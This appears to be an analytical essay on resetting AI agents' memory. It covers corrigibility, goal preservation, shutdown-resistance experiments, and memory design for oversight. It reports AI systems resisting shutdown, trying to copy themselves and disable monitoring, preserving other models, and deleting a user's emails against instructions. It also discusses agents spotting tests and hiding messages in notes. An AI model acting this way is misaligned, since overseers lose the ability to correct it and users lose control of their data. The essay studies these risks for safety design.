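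Clues that only suggest a task is real weaken testing less. If every clue the AI might see also has some minimum chance of appearing in a test, no clue guarantees that the task is real. Chen and colleagues prove that a developer can then still catch the hostile AI almost every time, given enough tests. But the number of tests can become impractical. If each test looks like a test to the AI with probability t, the number needed grows in proportion to t/(1 − t), which is 9 when t is 90% and 99 when t is 99%.

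Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often in scenarios it took to be real. That fits this worry, but the result doesn't measure how well the model could tell tests from real situations.

Developers also have to make sure the agent starts each test afresh. If an agent can leave messages for other runs, as happened in OpenAI's hacking tests, the tests are no longer independent. The agent in the next run can learn from those messages that it is in a test, or how the last one ended.

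The office agent's notes would be one of its best clues to whether it is being tested. After a month of real invoices and replies from real suppliers, it has little reason to suspect that the firm is a simulation. Resetting it every night removes that evidence and makes an ordinary morning look more like a test, provided the developer's tests include a convincing calendar and shared drive. The developer must also be able to tell whether the agent did the task properly, which is harder for a month of office work than for a mathematical proof.

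Even then, an agent may not comply if it expects a successor with similar goals. Chen and colleagues mention, without analysing it, that a misaligned AI has less reason to comply if it knows that failing the test will lead the developer to try another AI with similar preferences. The office agent would have less to lose by failing if it expected the supplier's next version to have the same goals.

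## Does an agent have reason to resist a reset?

The office agent reads its calendar, which might show that its memory will be reset at six this evening. An agent that postpones shutdowns could also postpone the reset, or copy its notes to the shared drive first. Whether it has any reason to do so depends on what it would lose in the reset, which depends on where its goal is stored.

### Corrigibility and goal preservation

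Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction. Soares and colleagues set out four conditions for corrigibility in 2015, which the philosopher David Thorstad lists in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair safety measures that break, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops. A reset alters the agent, so the definition covers resets as well as shutdowns.

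The argument that agents will tend to resist correction goes back to Steve Omohundro in 2008. As Chin (2026) explains in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Omohundro held that an efficient goal-directed system will try to improve its efficiency, gain resources, avoid shutdown and protect its goal from change, whatever the goal is. Nick Bostrom later restated this as a general thesis about instrumental tendencies. For example, an agent that wants invoices paid can expect fewer to be paid if its goal changes, so its present goal gives it a reason to prevent the change.

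Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, lists self-preservation and "desire preservation" separately. A shutdown usually threatens both, but a reset threatens only desire preservation because it leaves the agent running.

### What a reset costs the agent

Suppose an agent has a 0.9 chance of achieving its goal if nobody resets it, and resisting a reset carries a penalty of 0.4 on the same scale because it takes effort and people may notice.

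| The agent's goal | Chance of success after a reset | Loss from the reset | Does it resist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its parameters | 0.6 | 0.3 | No |
| In its memory | 0.05 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Only about the current session | 0.9 | 0 | No |

If the goal is in the parameters, a reset leaves the agent with the same goal but erases its practical knowledge, such as the supplier list. If the goal is in memory, the agent will pursue something else after the reset, and the original goal will be achieved only by luck. An agent that cares about nothing after its session, like the agents limited to one episode, has no reason to resist having its memory reset afterwards.

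An agent therefore has the most reason to prevent a reset that would remove its goal. An agent that doesn't resist a reset may be corrigible, or it may have a goal that the reset doesn't threaten.

What counts is whether the goal comes back, and text can come back too. The invoice task is only text, but the firm's software reloads it every morning, so a reset does it little harm. On the joint view, the goal may form again from similar work. Let r be the chance of this, as the agent estimates it, and suppose the agent then succeeds with probability 0.6. Its overall chance of success after a reset is

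0.6r + 0.05(1 − r)

The loss exceeds 0.4 whenever r is below about 0.82, so even an agent that expected its goal to return three times out of four would resist.

### Objections to the argument

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, rejects the claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't neglecting the means to any goal it has. This is a good point about an agent that changes its own goal, but it seems weaker against a reset, which somebody else carries out. At five o'clock the office agent still has its goal, and blocking the six o'clock reset is a means to it, so an agent that does nothing neglects a goal it has at the time.

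Thorstad objects that agents may have several goals, possibly including respect for what people want. Self-preservation might serve one goal and conflict with another, so no one can infer what an agent will do without specifying its goals and their weights. In the illustration, respect for the administrator's wishes would increase what an agent loses by resisting. If that loss rose to 0.9, no agent in the table would resist.

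Thorstad adds that people usually request a shutdown because they think something has gone wrong, so an agent that cares about the outcome should treat the request as evidence against carrying on. The same reasoning applies to a one-off reset, since an administrator who orders one has probably found something worrying in the notes. It doesn't apply to a reset that happens every night whatever the notes contain, because the agent learns nothing about them from it.

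These replies work only if the agent still cares about people's wishes, but the administrator most needs a reset when the agent's values have gone wrong. Thorstad answers that an agent can fall short of full alignment without being indifferent to people. He is also writing about existential catastrophe, where those who argue for the risk have to show that an agent would resist even after an emphatic warning. But Bengio and colleagues think developers should take precautions without waiting for proof when the possible harm is extreme and nobody knows how likely it is.

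A designer could even build an agent that has reason to welcome a reset. *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (Garcia, 2024) proposes an agent that earns points for serving a hidden goal and loses points for learning what that goal is. The agent can't delete anything from its memory, so whatever it learns about the goal lowers its score permanently. If somebody else's reset erased that knowledge, the score would presumably recover, so the agent might try to provoke a reset. Garcia doesn't discuss resets, and the design is purely theoretical.

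### Can an agent tell that its memory has changed?

An agent can resist a reset only beforehand, since afterwards it may not know it happened. Orseau and Ring studied this in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), using a model that treats memory as part of the environment. The agent's memory is a list of its past observations and actions, and a fixed policy uses it to choose the next action. The environment rewrites the list at every step. It can add the latest event accurately, delete some of the past or invent a new past. The agent has unlimited computing power but doesn't suspect that anyone can tamper with its memory.

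Their first theorem is that an agent can detect some false histories. The agent can work out what it would have done at each point in the list, given the observations recorded up to then. If the list shows a different action, the history is false. Suppose the office agent's policy is always to pay the older of two invoices first, but its log shows that it paid the newer one first. If the policy is deterministic and hasn't changed, somebody must have altered the log.

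The second theorem is that an environment can keep shortening the memory indefinitely while the memory still passes this check. For example, it might record ten steps accurately, then delete the last five and change the last observation that remains. Every action still in the list is what the agent would have done after the observations before it, so the agent finds nothing wrong. If the environment does this every ten steps, then after 100 steps it has altered the memory ten times, and the agent has a consistent record of only 50 steps.

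A memory reset shortens the record much further, but an empty history passes the same check because it contains no actions to compare. A reliable clock would show the agent that its record was too short. Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that even a clock wouldn't protect some reward-seeking agents, because the environment can substitute false histories of the right length once the agents' behaviour becomes predictable. The office agent is better placed than these agents because it may find sent mail it doesn't remember writing.

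Orseau and Ring's model can't be used to predict how an agent would respond to losing its goal, because it assumes the goal is stored outside memory. The environment can change only the agent's memory, while its code and its utility function (the rule that scores outcomes) stay fixed. An agent with a false history may act on false beliefs, but it still scores outcomes by the same rule, as in the first row of the table. Orseau and Ring suggest that altering memory could be a particularly effective way to change an agent's behaviour. This is possible in their model because new beliefs can change what an agent does even when its goal stays the same.

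### Three shutdown proposals applied to resets

Researchers have proposed several ways to stop agents from resisting shutdown or interruption. Applying them to memory resets takes some inference, because a shutdown ends the agent's activity while a reset lets it continue with a different memory.

Under *utility indifference*, which Soares and colleagues examined in their 2015 paper, the designer compensates the agent for being switched off by adding a term to its utility function equal to the utility it expects to lose. The agent then gains nothing by interfering. For a reset of the agent that stores its goal in memory, this term would be 0.85.

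The compensation has to match the loss. If a designer added 0.3 on the assumption that the goal was in the parameters, but the goal was in memory, the agent would still lose 0.55, which is enough to make it resist. If the compensation were too large, the agent would have a reason to get itself reset. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, describes the general difficulty as a knife edge. An agent with ordinary preferences is neutral about when it shuts down only if a short life and a long one are exactly equally good, so any improvement to either gives it a preference.

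The proposal also needs a utility function that the designer can edit, which a language model doesn't have. The designer would have to tell the model to be indifferent in its standing instructions or train the disposition into its parameters, because the first reset would erase an instruction kept in its notes.

*Safe interruptibility* comes from a 2016 paper by Orseau and Armstrong. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes this work as a way to make reinforcement learning agents that don't resist when people modify their actions. For example, the administrator might stop the office agent from sending mail for an hour. This changes what the agent does but leaves its memory intact. The method could therefore help when the administrator closes the session, but it doesn't directly address the loss of the notes, because an agent could accept every interruption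 and still copy its notes to the shared drive beforehand.

Thornley's proposal avoids the need for an exact balance by training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is roughly the agent's life, and its length is the number of steps before the agent shuts down. The agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, which by Thornley's definition means it chooses between them at random. Improving either trajectory by any amount doesn't change this.

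He compares this to a person who always prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but chooses at random when offered pistachio and either kind of mint. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent acts as if it couldn't affect its chance of shutdown at any moment. It therefore won't give up anything to avoid shutdown, even if, between lives of equal length, it prefers the one in which it makes more paperclips.

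Suppose the office agent will run until the 30th whether or not the administrator clears its memory on the 15th. Both trajectories have the same length, so the agent is free to prefer the one without the reset. If its goal is in memory, it still loses 0.85 from the reset and resists. This is an inference from Thornley's definition. He focuses on shutdown and sets aside the requirement that a corrigible agent submit to modification.

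A designer might instead count each session as a separate trajectory, so that a reset ended one and started another. By the same reasoning, the agent would then have no reason to give anything up for a longer session. But it could still prefer one session to another of the same length. If it cared about what happened at the end of the month, it might prefer a session in which it copied its goal to the shared drive before six o'clock.

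Thornley's training method depends on the agent being unable to observe or remember which trajectory lengths it chose before. The agent earns less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. If it could remember its choices, it could alternate between short and long trajectories and never learn to choose at random.

Thorstad objects that the proposal makes agents less useful. In one of his examples, an agent collecting coins on a small grid can press a button that extends the game by three steps. An ordinary agent often learns to press it because the extra time lets it collect more coins, whereas a neutral agent presses it only about half the time. Indifference to resets could make an agent less useful in a similar way. The firm would probably like its agent to save the supplier list before the administrator empties the notes, and an agent with no preference about resets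 might not do so.

### How often agents resist being stopped

Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and the models learned partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad, three of them (OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided the shutdown and answered further questions in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. Chin reports a rate of about 90% for Grok 4 under a strengthened instruction, so the rate may depend heavily on the exact wording.

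Researchers disagree about why the models resisted shutdown. Thorstad thinks the resistance is unsurprising because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think the shutdown mattered more. He cites follow-up work by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in which three models stopped resisting once the instructions gave shutdown priority and explained how to carry it out. The models still complied when told a more capable system would replace them. But Chin reports that models in Schlatter's line of research resisted more when told they would never run again. This should have made little difference if they cared only about finishing the maths problems.

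Newer models in more ordinary settings resist much less. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, tested seven models by inserting a request to stop into records of agents at work. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from a trusted operator. Refusing, postponing and carrying on with the task all counted as non-compliance. Across 63,000 tests, the overall non-compliance rate was 0.8% on bug-fixing tasks, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions.

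The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check. In a further experiment, they hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the agents read, where the right response was to ignore them. These are the results for the command-line tasks:

| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
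| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 carried on in nearly a quarter of runs when it couldn't verify a request to stop, but always stopped when it could verify the request. Some of what looks like resistance may therefore be caution about forged messages. The office agent would face the same problem if someone sent it an unsigned email asking it to delete its own notes.

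However, models sometimes resisted even after confirming that a request was genuine. These cases made up 61% of the non-compliant responses in the developers' sessions. Kimi K3 verified one scheduled shutdown and then asked for a delay because its finished fix was "unsubmitted". It treated a warning about its token budget as a reason to work faster. In all three settings, non-compliance was lowest when the models were told that the task itself had been cancelled, which fits the view that they mostly resist to finish their work.

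The reasons are still uncertain because another model labelled the explanations, and about half of the non-compliant responses on the bug-fixing tasks gave no explanation. The tests recorded only the model's response to the request, so they don't show how far it would have gone to keep running.

### Threatening memory alone

A shutdown notice threatens an agent's task, memory and continued operation at once, so we can't tell from its resistance which of them it is protecting. A search found no experiment that threatened only memory.

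If agents were protecting what they had accumulated in context, they should resist more as the session goes on. In data from Biyani and colleagues, non-compliance on the bug-fixing tasks did rise, from 0.3% early in the record to 1.2% at the end. But more of the models also claimed to be nearly finished by then, which would explain at least part of the rise. On the command-line tasks, non-compliance peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end. Neither pattern is good evidence that the models valued their context for its own sake.

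*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model that cited its memory as a reason to keep it running. It had been trained to treat its continued operation as worth preserving, and to argue against replacement by citing losses such as accumulated context and working relationships. In one test, it acted as a university help-desk assistant during an account migration. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model recommended keeping itself available and mentioned the troubleshooting context it had built up. This shows that training can produce the argument, but not that ordinary models care about their memory. The test also involved replacement rather than a reset.

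Apollo Research's 2024 tests of OpenAI's o1, which Chin also describes, came closer to threatening a goal. The prompt gave o1 a strongly worded goal, and o1 then found internal messages showing that developers planned to replace it because it wasn't performing as intended. It tried to copy itself in about 2% of tests and to disable its monitoring in about 5%. Without the strong wording, it tried to disable its monitoring in less than 1%. The goal was in the text, as in the second row of the table, but o1 again faced replacement, not just the loss of its memory.

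Another agent might resist a reset on behalf of the one facing it. Fortune (2026) reports a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models. If the firm ran several agents, one might keep a copy of another's notes and return it in the morning. The study suggests that the models may be imitating human concern for others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents.

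A direct test could give the office agent one of three notices about six o'clock:

- The administrator will restart it with all its notes intact.
- The administrator will empty its notes, but the standing instructions will restore its goal.
- The administrator will empty its notes, including the only copy of its goal.

The experimenter would record whether the agent postponed the reset or copied its goal somewhere the reset wouldn't reach. Copies of the supplier list should count separately, since saving them could be ordinary good work. If the agent is protecting its goal, its resistance should be strongest after the third notice. Repeating the test once all the invoices have been paid would help rule out unfinished work as the explanation. Unlike the prompts in the experiments by Das and colleagues, these prompts should not encourage the agent to pass on its goal.

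## How often to reset, and what a reset loses

An administrator who resets an agent's memory has to choose how often to do it and how much to erase. Frequent resets give a harmful goal less time to do damage, but they also destroy useful notes, including some that make the agent safer.

### A model of the schedule

The numbers here are illustrative and don't describe any real agent. Suppose each session has a 1% chance of adding a harmful goal to memory, and that the goal affects that session and every later one until the next reset. Suppose also that the trained policy misbehaves in 2% of sessions, whatever the memory contains.

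In the kth session after a reset, the memory is still clean with probability 0.99ᵏ, so the session goes well with probability 0.98 × 0.99ᵏ. If the administrator resets every K sessions, the share of affected sessions is

A(K) = 1 − 0.98 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ᴷ) / K

| Sessions between resets | Share of sessions affected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 7.2% |
| 30 | 15.8% |
| 100 | 38.5% |

The sum divided by K is an average of numbers below 1, so A(K) is above 1 − 0.98, or 2%, on any reset schedule. That 2% comes from the parameters. Resetting after every session still leaves A(K) almost one percentage point above 2%, because some goals arrive during a session and affect it before the reset.

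The benefit of more frequent resets shrinks quickly. Resetting every 10 sessions instead of every 100 lowers the share of affected sessions by about 31 percentage points, but resetting after every session lowers it by only about 4 more. The agent also has to relearn its job after each reset. If relearning takes C hours and each affected session does H hours' worth of damage, the average time lost per session is C/K + H × A(K) hours, where K is the number of sessions between resets and A(K) is the share of sessions affected. With C = 1, the loss is lowest at K = 10 if H = 2, and at K = 1 if H = 200. As long as resets are fairly frequent, the best interval is roughly √(2C / 0.01H), so damage has to be a hundred times worse to justify resetting ten times as often.

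The model overestimates the benefit of resets in two ways. Every reset in the model produces a clean memory, although summaries and shared files can bring a goal back. Everything in memory is also either harmful or neutral in the model, although some notes prevent misbehaviour.

### Limiting what one memory can affect

Alex Mallen's post for Redwood Research recommends periodic deletion as one of several ways to make an AI carry less from task to task. Developers could also give groups of instances separate memory banks, run some instances with no long-term memory, or return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the parameters) if the model keeps training during deployment.

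Giving each agent its own memory matters most when many copies work at once. Suppose ten agents like the one in the model share a memory, and a harmful goal written by any of them immediately affects them all. With a reset every ten sessions, about 41% of sessions are affected, compared with 7.2% if each agent has its own memory. But agents with separate memories can't use what the others have learned.

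An agent can also keep its notes while a copy of the same model that has never read them monitors its actions. Mallen points out that this copy may miss a bad action because it lacks the context, and that it costs more to run. The copy also has the same parameters as the agent, so it is most useful against goals acquired during deployment.

Mallen thinks three measures could remove much of the risk without making the agent much less capable: a monitor without memory, repeated safety audits during deployment, and asking the AI itself to look for harmful values spreading through its memory. He doesn't include periodic deletion. He acknowledges that the third measure is weak because an AI that agrees with a harmful note may not report it. Audits before release can't replace those during deployment, because developers can build a large artificial memory but can't easily reproduce months of agents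 choosing what to pass on.

### Designing memory so that people can erase it

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, considers how to build the memory in the first place. Episodic memory is memory of particular events that an agent took part in, such as last Tuesday's argument with a supplier. DeChant proposes four principles:

- People should be able to interpret the memories.
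- Users should be able to add and delete them.
- The format should allow users to detach memories from the rest of the system.
- The agent should not be able to edit them.

Agents have to create memories, so the last principle means that they should not change a memory once it exists. Otherwise, an agent whose reward depends on its own report of its work could get more reward by changing the record than by working better. Many current agents, including those that run on OpenClaw, don't follow this principle.

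Storing memories outside an agent's parameters matters because deleting information from a trained network is still unreliable. DeChant cites research in which developers thought they had removed information, but it could still be recovered. Human memory has a similar problem, since a single episode seems to be spread over many parts of the brain. An agent with detachable memory may be less capable because it can't combine its memories with everything else it knows as freely as a person can.

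DeChant also argues that an agent's own history is unusually easy to keep from it. Deleting a chemistry fact achieves little if the agent can look it up online, but the internet has no record of what the agent did last month. Deleting the history works less well for the office agent, which can reconstruct much of its month from sent mail.

The proposals differ in whether they need readable memory:

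| Measure | Does it need readable memory? | What the firm gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing all memory on a schedule | No | Useful notes as well as harmful ones |
| Separate memory banks | No | Learning shared between agents |
| Instances without memory | No | Ability on work that depends on past sessions |
| Deleting individual entries | Yes, or a reliable way to search it | Time spent finding every copy |
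| Returning to an earlier checkpoint | No, since it changes the parameters | Whatever the weights have learned since |

Plain text is the simplest readable format, but Mallen warns that using it may put a developer at a competitive disadvantage and that agents might easily hide messages in it.

### Rolling back a model that keeps learning

If an agent's parameters change during deployment, the administrator needs a clean earlier version to restore. Suppose the supplier retrains the office agent's model every three days on its recent work. On day 30, the firm notices that the agent has been postponing shutdowns, and the cause turns out to be the update on day 12. The supplier needs the version from day 9. If it keeps only the last five versions, the oldest is from day 18, and all five have the problem.

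The supplier can give each saved model the same test shutdown to find the right version. The notes have to be identical in every test, or a difference in memory could look like a difference in the parameters. After restoring the day 9 model, the supplier has to remove any harmful notes that later versions wrote, since the older model can read them. The supplier also has to check the records from the later period before training on them again.

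Rolling back a model requires the supplier to keep checkpoints for longer than it usually takes to discover a problem. A firm that rents access to a model may have no checkpoints of its own, so it can erase the agent's notes but must rely on the supplier for a rollback.

### Lost skills and corrections

The most visible loss from a reset is practical knowledge, as the island agents with blank memory files showed. With a nightly reset, the office agent would have to find the supplier list and the lease website again every day.

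A reset also erases corrections. Suppose an administrator finds one of the situations behind the trained policy's 2% failure rate and writes a note telling the agent how to handle it. If the note lowers the rate to 0.5%, erasing the note brings it back to 2%. The floor in the schedule model therefore applies only to resets, since a good note can lower the failure rate below it.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It started deleting them anyway. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent said afterwards that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails without her approval. It also said it had saved a new rule to its memory, requiring it to show its plan and get explicit approval before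 acting. Wiping that memory as a precaution would have erased this correction too.

### Lost safety instructions

Yue says the agent made the deletions because it lost her instruction to wait when the software compacted the session, replacing its text with a summary (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent had behaved well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was too big for the model's context, which triggered the compaction. She sent several messages telling the agent to stop, then ran to her computer to shut it down.

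This account is credible but comes from Yue alone, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also lists the case as her report. The cause may instead have been a leftover instruction to "be proactive". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had deleted all such instructions she could find, and may have missed one. The agent also told her later that it remembered her rule, but that isn't strong evidence against her explanation, because her question may have reminded it of the rule.

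In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues recreated the situation with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. Before compaction, the agent made no unauthorised deletions in any of 100 sessions, but afterwards it did in 30. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those, compared with 28 of the other 75. Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so losing the instruction explains much of the problem but probably not all.

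Compaction is an unscheduled partial reset that tends to keep the task but drop the limits on how to do it. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found this in models from early 2026 in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. Their agents had to rebuild a program without copying the original, basing their code on it or going online. On average, the first compaction summary dropped about one of these three rules and the tenth dropped about two, even though the software instructed the model to preserve constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7.

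The loss is easy to overlook because the agents' work was saved in files and their scores on this task barely changed. Salle and colleagues found that summaries of real coding sessions lost 6% of requirements about what to build but 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. They don't claim that losing the rules caused the cheating they saw in the programming task, since the cheating began before the first compaction.

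Rules that training has also put into the parameters survive compaction much better. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, some ordinary work, and then a request that would break the rule. With the full context, no model broke a rule. After compaction, violations rose to 50% for company policies, such as a ban on sending email outside the firm, but only to 6% for general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's personal data. Models often refuse to break those norms even when no one has stated them.

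Chen also had models act on summaries written by other models. GLM-5.1 broke company policies in 7% of runs when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used DeepSeek-V4's, so its low rate had depended largely on what it wrote down. With only 15 runs per combination, the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is large.

The remedy is to store rules where neither compaction nor a reset can remove them. In Chen's tests, violations didn't increase when the rule was in a system message that the software preserved, and they fell to zero when the software added the rule back after each compaction. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy constraints from the user's messages into a separate list. The list kept over 90% of them, while ordinary summaries kept 17% on average.

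For the office agent, this means putting safety rules in the standing instructions that the firm's software loads every morning. A nightly reset then helps preserve the rules, because the agent starts each day with their original wording. An agent left running for a month might be working from a summary of a summary.

### Lost records

After an incident, investigators need to know what the agent read and did. DeChant argues that explaining an agent's behaviour requires an accurate history, and would include both its actions and how its goals affected them. If the administrator empties the office agent's notes before anyone reads them, the firm may never learn whether a remark about the server came before or after the first postponed shutdown. MJ Rathbun's operator had the same trouble dating the lines in that agent's personality file.

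The firm can avoid this by copying the memory to an archive before each reset. The agent must not be able to read the archive, or the reset achieves little. The archive also creates a privacy risk, since it keeps things users may have wanted the agent to forget.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, by Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), proposes keeping a permanent log of raw events and periodically correcting the agent's revisable working memory against it. In the paper's example, repeated rewriting turns a user's recorded liking for mildly spicy food into a love of very spicy food, until the agent suggests ghost pepper wings. If each update adds at most ε of error, the total can reach Tε after T updates, but correcting the memory every N updates limits it to about Nε.

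That result assumes that each correction removes nearly all the accumulated error, and Lam and colleagues haven't tested the design. The design also deals with distortion rather than bad aims. If the office agent did write that it should stay on, an accurate log contains the remark, and restoring the memory from the log could restore the remark.

### Selective deletion or a full reset

Deleting only the harmful entries would preserve the agent's skills and corrections, but someone has to recognise them. In the schedule model, if a reviewer checks the memory every ten sessions instead of erasing it, and each check has an 80% chance of clearing any harmful goal, 9.4% of sessions are affected in the long run, compared with 7.2% for full resets. For most firms, keeping the notes would be worth the higher rate.

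The result is much worse if the reviewer misses the same kinds of entry every time. Suppose one harmful goal in five looks harmless to every reviewer. Such goals then enter memory in 0.2% of sessions and are never removed by review. After 500 sessions, the memory has a 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of containing at least one. A full reset removes these goals even if no one recognises them.

A firm can review the agent's notes often and erase all of them occasionally. After a full reset, the firm could restore a short list of approved items, such as supplier details and past corrections, in wording that a person has checked or rewritten. The reviewer then has to decide what is worth keeping, which is easier than finding everything harmful in a month of notes. For example, the reviewer would restore Yue's rule about getting approval, but would leave out an odd remark about keeping the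 server running unless there was a reason to include it.
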